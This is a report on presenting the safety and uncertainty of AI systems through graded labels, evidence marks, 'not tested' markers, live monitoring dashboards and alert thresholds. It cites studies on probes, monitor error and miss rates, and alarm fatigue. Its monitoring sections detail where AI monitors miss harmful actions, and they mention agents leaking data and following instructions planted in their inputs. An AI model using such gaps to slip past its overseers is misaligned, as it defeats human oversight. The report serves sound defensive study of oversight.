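A range doesn't show how good the underlying test was. In medicine, many guideline writers show this with a separate symbol from a system called GRADE, rating the evidence for each outcome as high (⊕⊕⊕⊕), moderate (⊕⊕⊕◯), low (⊕⊕◯◯) or very low (⊕◯◯◯). Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers take away points for five weaknesses: flawed studies, conflicting results, evidence from different patients or treatments, wide margins of error, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They can add points, for example for a very large effect. The strength of the recommendation is rated separately, so a guideline can strongly recommend something on weak evidence.

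AI ratings have weaknesses similar to all five that GRADE considers. An example of the third, indirectness, is testing a chatbot on invented requests and then selling it to a bank. GRADE relies on reviewers' judgement, but it requires them to state which weakness led them to deduct a point.

In *Symbols Were Superior to Numbers for Presenting Strength of Recommendations to Health Care Consumers*, Elie Akl and colleagues (2007) compared symbols with numbers and letters in a randomised trial. With symbols, 74 per cent of participants understood how strong a recommendation was, compared with 14 per cent with numbers. Participants understood the quality of the evidence about equally well with letters and symbols. An issuer whose grade is already a letter should probably use symbols for the quality of the evidence, so that readers don't confuse the two.

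Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, has a similar scheme for AI. In *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*, Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) score a system for one task on five dimensions, each from level 1 (not addressed) to level 4 (comprehensive). A system reaches a level only if it meets all of that level's requirements. They scored ChatGPT (running GPT-4) for answering questions about nuclear science, and PhaseNet, a model that detects the arrival of earthquake waves.

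| Dimension | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

The performance row rates how well the system's performance is known, so a system that performs badly could get a 4 if it has been measured thoroughly. ChatGPT ranked 7th on a public leaderboard but got a 2, because the evidence came from general science questions and included no measure of uncertainty. This is a useful correction to ordinary rankings, where a system can look good by placing high on the wrong test.

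Some other rows work differently. Safety and usability partly rate the product itself, such as whether it has guardrails, so a 3 can mean solid evidence in one row and a convenient interface in another. A 1 can also mean different things. ChatGPT has a 1 for transparency because OpenAI keeps the model's weights private. PhaseNet has a 1 for bias and robustness because nobody estimated its robustness, and a 1 for safety because it has no guardrails. The rating is the same in all three cases, although a buyer would respond differently to private weights, a missing test and a missing safeguard.

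Steinmetz and colleagues aim for trust calibration, by which they mean that people trust a system as much as it deserves and no more. They found the model very useful in their own discussions, but they report no experiment on whether the scores help readers calibrate their trust.

### Fading colours and calibrated words

Colour can show both a value and its uncertainty. *Value-Suppressing Uncertainty Palettes* (Michael Correll, Dominik Moritz and Jeffrey Heer, 2018) presents colour scales that offer fewer shades as uncertainty increases. One version has eight colours for the most certain values, then four, then two, and a single colour for the least certain. In the paper's crowdsourced experiments, people gave more weight to uncertainty when making decisions with these scales than with ordinary maps that vary value and uncertainty independently.

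The same idea would work with letters. An issuer could print A, B, C or D when the evidence is strong, only "A–B" or "C–D" when it is moderate, and no grade when it is weak. Readers would then see only the distinctions that the evidence supports.

However, faded colour is risky for a safety rating because readers might mistake a poorly measured hazard for a mild one, as they did with the wildfire map. Alan MacEachren and colleagues (2012) found in *Visual Semiotics & Uncertainty Visualization* that people took blurred edges, but not weaker colour, as a natural sign of uncertainty. For a chatbot with little evidence behind its rating, a grey patch with a question mark would be safer than a pale green one.

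Expressing uncertainty in words takes even less space but causes more confusion. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the report, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

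Calibrated words, each with a published range, are meant to fix this. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for example, uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90 per cent. David Budescu and colleagues tested the panel's terms on people in 24 countries for *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014). People took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended. They came closer to the intended meanings when the numerical range appeared next to the word in the sentence. Readers would learn more from Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" risk if each term came with a range, though the company would then have to estimate one.

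### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Showing that a number was uncertain only slightly reduced people's trust in it and its source in experiments by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020). This matters to issuers, who may worry that showing uncertainty on a label will make readers distrust it. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants read only a figure, while others also read a numerical range or a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, and trust fell mostly after the verbal statement.

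Later research supports this distinction. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty Around Statistics, on Public Trust* (Kerr et al., 2023) reports an international survey experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. Giving a numerical range slightly reduced trust in the number, if at all, and didn't affect trust in the source. Its follow-up studies found similarly small effects for forecasts and for economic and environmental figures. Vague statements of uncertainty could damage trust in both the number and its source, although the effect varied by country and context. "C (B–C)" should therefore damage trust less than "C; results may vary", and it is more informative.

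Issuers may find disagreement between experts harder to admit than a margin of error. *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice, 2020) found that reports of experts disagreeing tended to have negative effects, while error ranges and probabilities were usually harmless or even helpful. This gives an issuer a motive to publish its margin of error and keep its raters' disagreements private. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, but it could still print the highest and lowest grade for each company without naming the reviewers.

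People also trust evidence less when the issuer labels it as weak. For *The Effects of Quality of Evidence Communication on Perception of Public Health Information About COVID-19*, Claudia Schneider and colleagues (2021) showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about eye protection against COVID-19. People told that the evidence was low quality trusted it less and thought eye protection less effective than those told nothing about its quality. People told that the evidence was high quality responded much like those told nothing, so people treated unlabelled evidence as if it were good.

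For an AI rating, that loss of trust may be what the reader needs. These experiments measured trust in a figure or its publisher, but a buyer also has to decide how far to trust the chatbot. If the only evidence for Tern's safety is 30 easy prompts, it is right for the label to make the buyer more cautious.

### A mark for "not tested"

Schneider's result is a strong argument for marking gaps explicitly, since readers are unlikely to doubt a rating unprompted. The International Union for Conservation of Nature's Red List of threatened species has two such marks. It uses "Not Evaluated" for species that nobody has assessed against the criteria, and "Data Deficient" for those that assessors had too little information to place. An AI label could use "not tested" and "inconclusive" in the same way, and "inconclusive" would also suit the models that developers place at a higher level as a precaution.

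Species that the Red List labels Data Deficient seem more likely to be threatened than those it has enough data to rate. Jan Borgelt and colleagues (2022), in *More Than Half of Data Deficient Species Predicted to Be Threatened by Extinction*, trained a model on well-studied species and applied it to 7,699 Data Deficient ones. It classed 56 per cent as threatened, compared with 28 per cent of the species with enough data. Untested AI risks could also be worse than average if developers tend to skip the tests they expect to fail.

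There are two sensible objections to the mark: the list of things nobody has tested is endless, and an honest evaluator who prints ten gaps will look worse than a careless one who prints none. A shared, fixed list of headings solves most of this, because every issuer then has to fill in or leave open the same boxes. An issuer might start with the four risk categories in the EU's code of practice.

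A harder objection is that developers may prefer "not tested" to a bad grade. If Plover 4's developer had skipped the test on biological weapons, the chatbot's mean score would have been 85 instead of 70. The mark therefore needs a rule, such as withholding the overall grade while a critical category remains untested. The issuer still prints "not tested" instead of the lowest grade because buyers who see that a test is missing can ask for it, whereas a D would leave them only the option of looking for another product.

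Tern 2's label can now carry all of this:

C (B–C), evidence ●●○○; fraud D (C–D); not tested: tools, long chats

| Part | What it adds |
|---|---|
| C (B–C) | The overall grade and the grades that sampling error allows |
| evidence ●●○○ | Two of four points, after one deduction for using a single judge and one for using invented requests |
| fraud D (C–D) | The weakest topic, with a range of its own |
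| not tested | Risks on the fixed list for which there are no results |

The dots follow GRADE, except that a wide margin of error doesn't take off a point. The range already shows the margin, and counting it twice would make small tests look worse than they are. The whole line has 68 characters, not counting the version and expiry date. A bank planning to let Tern make payments can see from the line that the tests didn't cover payments, which it could not have learned from "C, fraud D".

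The dots are the part readers are most likely to misunderstand. On a label reading "D, evidence ●●●●", someone could take the four dots for top marks in safety, which would be a serious mistake. The word "evidence" therefore has to stay next to the dots, even though it takes up more space than they do.

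## Status displays for people supervising a running system

A live display, unlike a published grade, changes by the second, competes for attention with everything else in the room and has to prompt action. The bank's supervisor needs one to know which of Tern 2's conversations to stop. People in nuclear control rooms and hospital wards have used live displays for decades, so there is more evidence about the displays used there than about displays for AI.

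### Nuclear control rooms

The accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, set off more than 100 alarms in its first few minutes. The presidential commission on the accident found that operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The industry chose to add new equipment to existing control rooms instead of rebuilding them, according to the progress report *Safety parameter display system*. One addition was the safety parameter display, a screen that summarises the state of the plant. *Safety parameter display systems* reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved it for all nuclear plants in November 1980. In an emergency, the display helps the crew judge whether the plant is safe and whether they need to act to protect the core, according to the NRC's *Safety Parameter Display System (SPDS)*.

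The display covers a few safety functions instead of hundreds of machines. The international standard, IEC's *Functional Design Criteria for a Safety Parameter Display System* (1988), lists control of the nuclear reaction, cooling of the core, coolant system integrity, radioactivity, and containment integrity. OSIsoft's *Safety Parameter Display System Using PI* (2002) describes the version at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which received 5,500 data points every one to five seconds and had 14 required screens and 51 supplementary ones.

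A company that runs 500 AI agents could do the same. Its supervisor might have five lights instead of 500, showing whether the agents are keeping to their permissions, whether data is going only to approved places, whether spending is within limits, whether the monitors are working, and whether staff can still stop an agent. The last two matter because a broken monitor could hide any other fault, and losing the ability to stop an agent could prolong it.

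### One shape or separate gauges

Some nuclear plant displays combine the main measurements into a single shape, such as an octagon with one measurement at each corner. Designers scale the measurements so that a plant running normally produces a regular octagon and a fault distorts it. The operator should then notice a problem without reading eight gauges.

In *Information Integration and the Object Display* (1987), Melody Carswell and Christopher Wickens had people monitor simulated systems with three related values, shown either as a triangle or as three bars. People were better at detecting faults in the relationship between the values with the triangle, but better at checking each value separately with the bars.

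Penelope Sanderson and colleagues (1989) showed that a single shape isn't necessary even for the first task. In *Object Displays Do Not Always Support Better Integrated Task Performance*, they arranged the bars so that the tops formed a straight line when the system was normal, and people did better with the bars than with the triangle. It seems to matter most that a fault breaks a visible pattern. A row of bars with the same normal height would suit someone supervising an AI system well, because she could see both that something had changed and which measurement had changed.

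### Hospital observation charts

Nurses record a patient's pulse, blood pressure and other vital signs on an observation chart, and anyone who reads it should notice if the patient is getting worse. Melany Christofidis, Mark Horswill and colleagues (2016) tested which layouts help readers do this, in *Observation Chart Design Features Affect the Detection of Patient Deterioration*. They showed 205 people with no chart experience 64 sets of real patient data, displayed on eight chart designs, and asked whether any reading was abnormal.

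People answered faster when vital-sign charts showed readings as dots on a graph instead of written numbers, and when abnormal values were marked by coloured bands on the graph instead of in a separate table. They also made fewer errors with these features, but only on charts without early-warning scores, which nurses work out from the readings. People answered faster with the score rows grouped together when the rows were empty, but with each row next to its vital sign when they were filled in. Someone who tests an empty mock-up of a dashboard could therefore choose the wrong layout.

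In *A Human Factors Approach to Observation Chart Design Can Trump Health Professionals' Prior Chart Experience* (2013), the same group found that doctors and nurses did best with a carefully designed chart even if they were used to another kind. In a 2014 experiment, the group found no advantage in plotting heart rate and blood pressure on the same graph, although many doctors and nurses believed it would help them spot deterioration.

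A good chart doesn't guarantee that staff will respond. *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts* reports that in about 22 per cent of calls to hospitals' rapid response teams, staff had failed to respond to a patient's deterioration even though the chart already showed readings that should have triggered a call.

### From a score to an alert

Live monitoring of an AI system has three steps:

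1. A monitor gives each action or output a score for how likely it is to be harmful.
2. If the score is above a threshold, the system raises an alert.
3. A person or a program responds, for example by blocking the action.

The monitor can be a second language model that reads the text, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activity. A probe costs very little to run because it reuses calculations the model has already made. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) put the cost of their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of checking with a language model. Their work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

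*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that produces a new score for every token (a word or part of a word). In the paper's example of a harmful request, the score starts near zero and climbs as the request unfolds. The system raises an alert at the first token whose score is above the threshold, so it can step in before the model has finished answering.

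With a single threshold, the system must decide even when the score is ambiguous, so Kramár and colleagues also tested two thresholds. Their system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a larger model to decide. Sending about 8 per cent of requests to the larger model produced fewer errors than using either the probe or the larger model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

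The response can also have several stages. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that checks a programming agent's commands before they run. If the monitor blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and hands over to a person. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's classifiers pass suspicious cases to an automated investigator, which can page staff. The 20% in the title is a share of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

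An alert's timing determines what it can be used for. An earlier OpenAI monitor for internal coding agents reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports. A red light from that monitor could start an investigation but couldn't prevent the action. But a monitor that judges each action immediately and separately can miss a harmful plan made up of acceptable steps. OpenAI now argues that checking single actions is not enough for agents that work for hours or days.

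### Why most red lights are false alarms

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are real, or 0.94 per cent. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each alert, checking them all would take 336 hours. In general, if h is the share of actions that are harmful, c the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless actions that it flags, then

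share of alerts that are real = hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

For half of the alerts to be real, f would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.0095 per cent, or one harmless action in 10,500.

The alerts are still informative, because the chance that an action is harmful is 1 in 10,000 before an alert and about 1 in 106 after one. That may justify an automatic pause. If a pause always prevents the harm, it is worthwhile whenever a harmful action would do more than about 105 times as much damage as a needless pause. By that standard, delaying a payment for ten seconds is easily justified if it could prevent an account from being stolen, but shutting down the bank's whole customer service line may not be.

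When only about 1 in 100 alerts is real, a red light labelled "Attack in progress" would be wrong about 99 times out of 100. A better message would be "Possible data leak, agent 14. Transfer paused. About 1 in 100 of these alerts is real. Check the recipient." It tells the supervisor what has happened, how likely the alert is to be real and what to do.

A second check can increase the share of red alerts that are real. If it confirmed 90 per cent of the real alerts and 1 per cent of the false ones, about 86 real alerts and 100 false ones would remain, so nearly half would be real. The display could use amber for actions awaiting the second check and keep red for those it confirms. But the two checks together would miss about 14 of the 100 harmful actions, compared with 5 for the first check alone.

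### Error rates in practice

Published error rates for monitors of this kind are often better than 1 per cent, though each covers a different kind of case.

| Monitor | Harmless cases flagged | Harmful cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Probe by Alfano and colleagues | 0.56% of 3,217 coding sessions | 6.9% of harmful passages |
| Probe by Kramár and colleagues | 0.7% of short coding requests | 8.6% of short attack requests |
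| Command monitor by Anthropic | 0.4% of 10,000 commands | 17% of 52 dangerous commands |

Adding a second check to Anthropic's command monitor reduced the share of harmless commands wrongly flagged from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent, but raised the share of dangerous commands that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The test included only 52 dangerous commands, so the true share that gets through both checks could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

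*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic also tried a probe followed by a larger classifier on real conversations. The system ran in the background for a month from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent of all traffic. In a million conversations, that would be 55,000 second checks and 500 alerts. If 100 of those conversations were harmful and the system caught 95 of them, 19 per cent of the alerts would be correct.

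The false-alarm rate also depends on who uses the system. At the same threshold, the probe by Alfano and colleagues flagged 5.44 per cent of harmless sessions in their main test and about a tenth of that on ordinary coding work. Kramár and colleagues' probe flagged 6.7 per cent of harmless questions about cybersecurity, about ten times its rate on ordinary requests. A security company that relied on the figure for ordinary traffic would greatly underestimate its false alarms. In Kramár and colleagues' attack tests, the same probe missed between 2 and 42 per cent of attacks, depending on the test.

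Developers often summarise a monitor by how well it ranks cases, but a monitor that ranks cases well can still be useless as an alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe that predicted whether an agent would follow malicious instructions planted in its data. The probe scored an unsafe attempt higher than a safe one about 92 per cent of the time. But when Gao set the threshold to allow false alarms in 5 per cent of cases, the probe caught none of the 38 unsafe cases. The test was small, but the result is consistent with a true detection rate of at most about 8 per cent, which would still be very poor. Thresholds also did not hold on new data, where two versions of the monitor set for at most 10 per cent false alarms produced 18.7 and 20.0 per cent.

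A long task also gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. If each of ten harmless steps independently has a 5 per cent chance of triggering one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. In practice, false alarms cluster. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe for detecting when agents are about to leak information and found at least one flag in 59 per cent of episodes, compared with the 69 per cent expected if flags were independent. A supervisor who stops a whole task at the first alert needs to know the false-alarm rate per task, which is much higher than the rate per action.

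In that study, 24 per cent of the flagged actions were real leaks. The share would be far lower in a company where leaks are rare.

### Cars that show their uncertainty

Drivers of partly automated cars have a job similar to that of people supervising an AI system. They watch a system that usually works and must take over when it doesn't. Several research groups have tested whether showing drivers the car's confidence level helps.

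*Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (Tove Helldin and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulator study of 59 Swedish drivers in a car that drove itself through snow. Only one group saw a continuous display of the car's ability to cope. Drivers with the display took control faster when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less than the other group did.

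In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Johannes Beller and colleagues tested a symbol that appeared when a car's automation was unsure. They report that drivers who saw it had more time left before a collision when the automation failed. These drivers knew more about the car's limits but trusted it more. Trust rose in this study and fell in the other, but drivers handled failures better in both. How people respond when the system fails is a better test of a display than how much they say they trust it.

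Kunze and colleagues showed drivers of automated cars the system's uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number. The drivers took over more safely, but the display increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks. A person supervising 50 AI agents would have 50 heartbeats to follow, so a display that shows uncertainty only for the few agents near a threshold would probably work better.

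### Alarm fatigue

People who see many false alarms start to ignore the real ones. According to *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), studies of clinical monitoring systems have found that 86 to 99 per cent of alerts are false. *Veritas-RPM* (2026) links high alarm volumes to slower responses and lower trust among clinicians. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts in one large computer security operation were connected to a real attack.

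Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with AI agents on this problem. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers blocked it, while Anthropic's automated monitor blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

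The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real programmer, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start. In real use, people approve 97 per cent of such requests but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones.

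Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the effect of sending more cases to a tiring reviewer. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 cases and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. Sending all 125 actions to the reviewer let 57 per cent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42 per cent when only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions were sent. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions and aren't evidence about real people. Anthropic's testers did get worse with time, as Turan assumes, but they were far from perfect even at the start.

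A company should set its alert threshold partly by how many alerts its staff can examine properly. If three reviewers can each handle 40 alerts a day and a monitor sends them 1,000, they can carefully check only 120.

### Flickering near a threshold

A score that hovers around a threshold can make a light flicker. With a threshold of 0.80, readings of 0.79, 0.81, 0.78, 0.82 and 0.79 would turn the light on and off twice, although the score has barely changed. The supervisor may take this for two incidents or for a faulty light.

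One remedy is to turn the light on and off at different thresholds. If it comes on at 0.80 and goes out only below 0.60, the same five readings produce one continuous alert. Another is to average recent scores, so a single odd reading has little effect. Cunningham and colleagues do this with their probe because one token with a wrongly high score could otherwise flag a harmless conversation.

Averaging delays real alerts. Suppose the display gives each new score and the previous average equal weight, and the average stands at 0.10. One reading of 0.95 raises it only to 0.53, so the light stays off. If the score stays at 0.95, the average rises to 0.74 and then 0.84, and the light comes on at the third reading. For a probe that scores every token, this delay is a fraction of a second. If each reading is a completed action, such as a bank transfer, three harmful transfers have gone through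 by the time the light comes on.

The record of an alert should stay on screen until someone has dealt with it, even if the score falls, because an agent that leaked a file a minute ago may be behaving normally now.

### What a green light means

At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, whether or not the valve had actually closed, and operators took this to mean that it had.

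A green light on an AI display can mislead in the same way, because it means only that the monitor has found nothing above its threshold. In the example with 1,000,000 actions, five harmful ones happened while the light was green. The light would also be green if the threshold were far too high. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers of disease data who couldn't tell whether a day had few interesting alerts because it was calm or because the alarm was badly set. They eventually gave up on the alerts and inspected the data by hand.

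In one of Gao's tests, the monitor had no alarm threshold because only 23 independent safe examples were available, and Gao's method needs at least 59 to set a threshold for 5 per cent false alarms. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, which a dashboard could misleadingly report as no false alarms. Gao recommends that dashboards give no result in such cases. A grey light marked "not monitored" would do this. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) explains that a probe depends on the internal workings of one version of a model, so the same light would also suit a probe after a model update.

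OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents is an example of a long green period. According to IT Brief Australia, it covered tens of millions of sessions in five months, and none triggered the highest severity level. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts. The monitor also flagged every case that employees reported separately, which is reassuring, although employees can report only what they notice. Many of the moderate alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system, which is evidence that the monitor was working during this period.

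Other operators could run such tests every day and put the result next to the light. The display would replace "Safe" with "No alerts in 41,200 actions since 09:00. Test cases caught today: 19 of 20. Not monitored: voice calls."

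## How people respond to labels on AI systems

Researchers mostly test warning signs and food labels for whether people understand them, but they more often test AI labels for whether people trust the product. Greater trust doesn't show that people understood the label, because a label can raise trust in a bad product as easily as in a good one.

| Outcome | What it means for a buyer looking at Tern 2 |
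|---|---|
| Understanding | She knows that a C stands for a failure rate of 8 to 20 per cent |
| Trust | She believes that Tern will behave safely |
| Intention to use | She would buy it |
| Calibration | She trusts Tern more than worse chatbots and less than better ones |

Calibration is the hardest to measure, because the experimenter has to know how good the product is. Suppose people expect a chatbot to get 70 per cent of answers right, and a label raises their estimate to 80. If the chatbot gets 90 per cent right, the label reduces their error from 20 points to 10. If it gets 60 per cent right, the label increases their error from 10 points to 20. Trust rises by the same amount in both cases, so a study that measures only trust can't distinguish a useful label from a harmful one.

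### Colours with no criteria behind them

Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested a traffic-light label on 100 people in Germany and Austria. The products were smart fridges and voice assistants with invented brands and AI-generated pictures. The label was a small traffic light with one circle filled in, green for high trustworthiness, yellow for intermediate and red for low. Participants read that the colour showed how far a product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI, and they read a short description of each.

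Each participant rated 16 products, four with a green label, four with yellow, four with red and four with none. Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose from red to yellow to green, with extremely strong statistical evidence. Participants then saw pairs of labels and said how much more they would pay for a product with the better colour. The premium was smaller for going from red to yellow than from yellow to green or from red to green. The colours did not affect how people rated the brands afterwards, although each brand had appeared with only one product. Half the products also carried a line of advertising, which did not affect any of the ratings.

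However, the colours weren't based on any criteria. Pfeuffer assigned them at random to fictional products, so a participant who trusted a green fridge more than a red one had learned nothing about either. The experiment shows that labels move people's opinions in the direction of the colour, but not that they make those opinions more accurate, because the products had no actual trustworthiness to judge. Pfeuffer deliberately left out real criteria to keep them from influencing the result, and because she thinks researchers can't yet score a product's trustworthiness objectively. These are sound reasons for the design, but the experiment doesn't support her further conclusion that such labels help people calibrate their trust.

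The set-up also made the colours hard to ignore. Every participant saw all the colours in one session and knew little else about the products. When they named a price, they saw only two labels and no product. In a shop, prices, reviews and habit also influence what people choose. In food label research, most designs that improved understanding did not change what people bought.

People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly reacted more strongly to the labels, trusting green-labelled products more than other participants did and red-labelled products less. Pfeuffer treats this as tentative, partly because many ratings were already near the bottom of the scale. If the finding holds, knowing about AI does not protect people against an empty label and may even lead them to take it more seriously.

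An experimenter could separate a label's persuasive effect from the information it gives by showing some buyers true labels and others false ones. Suppose groups of 100 buyers each choose between two chatbots with failure rates of 4 and 12 per cent. Without labels, 50 pick the safer one. With correct labels, 80 do, so the labels inform them. If the experimenter swaps the labels and only 20 pick the safer one, the labels are just as persuasive but mislead buyers. Buyers shown true labels and those shown false ones might report the same trust in the chatbot they chose.

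### Products without a label

Pfeuffer's participants rated unlabelled products much like those with a yellow label on trust, acceptance and intention to use. Trust in the unlabelled products averaged about 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (2025) reports the same pattern in Pfeuffer's earlier experiment, which tested a data security and privacy label with 102 people. Those participants rated the unlabelled products before they saw any labels, so they might have picked the middle of the scale because they had nothing to compare the products with. In the later experiment, she mixed labelled and unlabelled products, and participants still put the unlabelled ones in the middle.

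Pfeuffer calls it a bias to assume that an unlabelled product deserves a middle rating, and argues that the law should require labels with several levels. But the assumption is reasonable if an unlabelled product is equally likely to deserve red, yellow or green. It becomes a mistake when unlabelled products are worse than average, as they probably would be under a voluntary scheme. Suppose three developers would get green, four yellow and three red. If buyers treat unlabelled products as yellow, developers with red products gain by leaving the label off, and those with yellow products gain nothing by paying for one. Only the three green products are labelled, and the other seven are worse than yellow on average.

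Economists often expect buyers to infer that a developer who shows no label is hiding a bad result. If buyers assumed the worst about unlabelled products, developers whose products would get a yellow label would have a reason to apply for one. Nobody told Pfeuffer's participants why some products had no label, so they had no reason to be suspicious. It would be worth repeating the experiment with "not tested" printed on those products, or after telling participants that developers can choose whether to show their result.

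### What readers say they understand

Emmerson and colleagues surveyed 21 people about the online dashboard of the Systemic Risk Index. Participants explored the dashboard freely and then rated 13 statements from 1 to 5. The table shows how many participants gave some of these statements a 4 or 5.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| I understand what the score represents | 20 |
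| It is clear whether higher is better | 20 |
| I can tell a worst-case result from an average | 17 |
| I can easily find the source, method and limits behind a score | 15 |
| I can read the grades without relying on colour | 13 |
| I can distinguish missing measurements from poor performance | 12 |
| The dashboard makes clear that one score can't show an organisation is "safe" | 12 |
| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 |

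At least ten people were therefore confident that they knew what the score represents but not confident that they knew what it leaves out. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, even in such a small group. It's also worrying for a safety rating, because someone who can read a B+ but doesn't know its limits may rely on it for an untested use.

The survey can't show how common this is. Emmerson and colleagues used a convenience sample, made up of whoever was easy to recruit, and collected no information about who the participants were. They also measured only what people reported about themselves, as they acknowledge. None of the 20 had to show that they understood the score. The British participants who read risk matrices did have to answer questions, and they got fewer than half right. A stricter test of the dashboard might include a question such as whether a high grade for cyber offence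 means that a model can't write malware. The correct answer is no, because the grade measures behaviour, not capability.

Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) came closer to observing real misunderstandings in *Bridging the Communication Gap* by interviewing 16 people while they looked at labels. All but one had practical experience with AI, and most were developers, engineers or researchers. The labels copied the EU energy label and rated two image recognition models on energy use, accuracy, speed and robustness.

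Most participants liked the format. One said it was like shopping for a washing machine, and several thought it would help them explain a choice of model to managers or customers. Participants also made 20 remarks that showed confusion about how the separate ratings combined into the overall grade, 18 about robustness and 14 about the colours. One participant thought "robustness" meant that the model rarely made things up, when it referred to how well the model copes with images altered to fool it. Another asked what green was supposed to mean for him. Some didn't notice that the icons had colours until a second label appeared next to the first.

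The participants knew more about AI than most buyers do. Three called themselves experts and eight had trained models on their own data. If they misread "robustness", an issuer can't expect a hospital's purchasing department to understand it from the word alone. However, one confused participant could have made several of the remarks, so the number of remarks may be higher than the number of people confused. Fischer and colleagues also recruited partly through their own networks and tested labels they had made themselves, so participants may have been polite about the format, though politeness can't explain the misreadings.

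Participants also paid more attention to energy use after seeing it on a label than they had when describing their own needs earlier in the interview. The headings on a safety label could shift attention in the same way. A buyer who sees grades for cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud and self-harm may give less thought to privacy, even if privacy is the main risk in her own use.

### Certificates and seals

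A certificate is simpler than a graded label, because a product either has it or doesn't. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, chosen to match the census. They used the Swiss Digital Trust Label, an existing label for digital services. To get it, a company must pass an outside audit against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The label lasts three years, with two more audits in that time.

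Participants considered AI systems in three low-stakes situations (music recommendations, route planning and price comparison) and three high-stakes ones (medical diagnosis, hiring and loans). The label raised trust and willingness to use the AI in both kinds of situation, and the effect was larger where the stakes were high.

The label's criteria apply to digital services in general, such as encrypting data, keeping the service running and not charging some users more than others, so a medical AI could meet them and still miss a tumour. Some interviewees saw this problem, since the label eased their worries about privacy more than their worries about how well the AI performs. They also found "fair" ambiguous and strongly preferred independent audits. The survey measured how much the label raised trust, but not whether people trusted only the qualities that the auditors had checked.

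In a preregistered online study, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024, *In seal we trust?*) found that seals generally did not affect how much participants trusted an AI system. Trust did increase among those who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants wanted verification more than any other kind of assurance, although they understood verification seals least.

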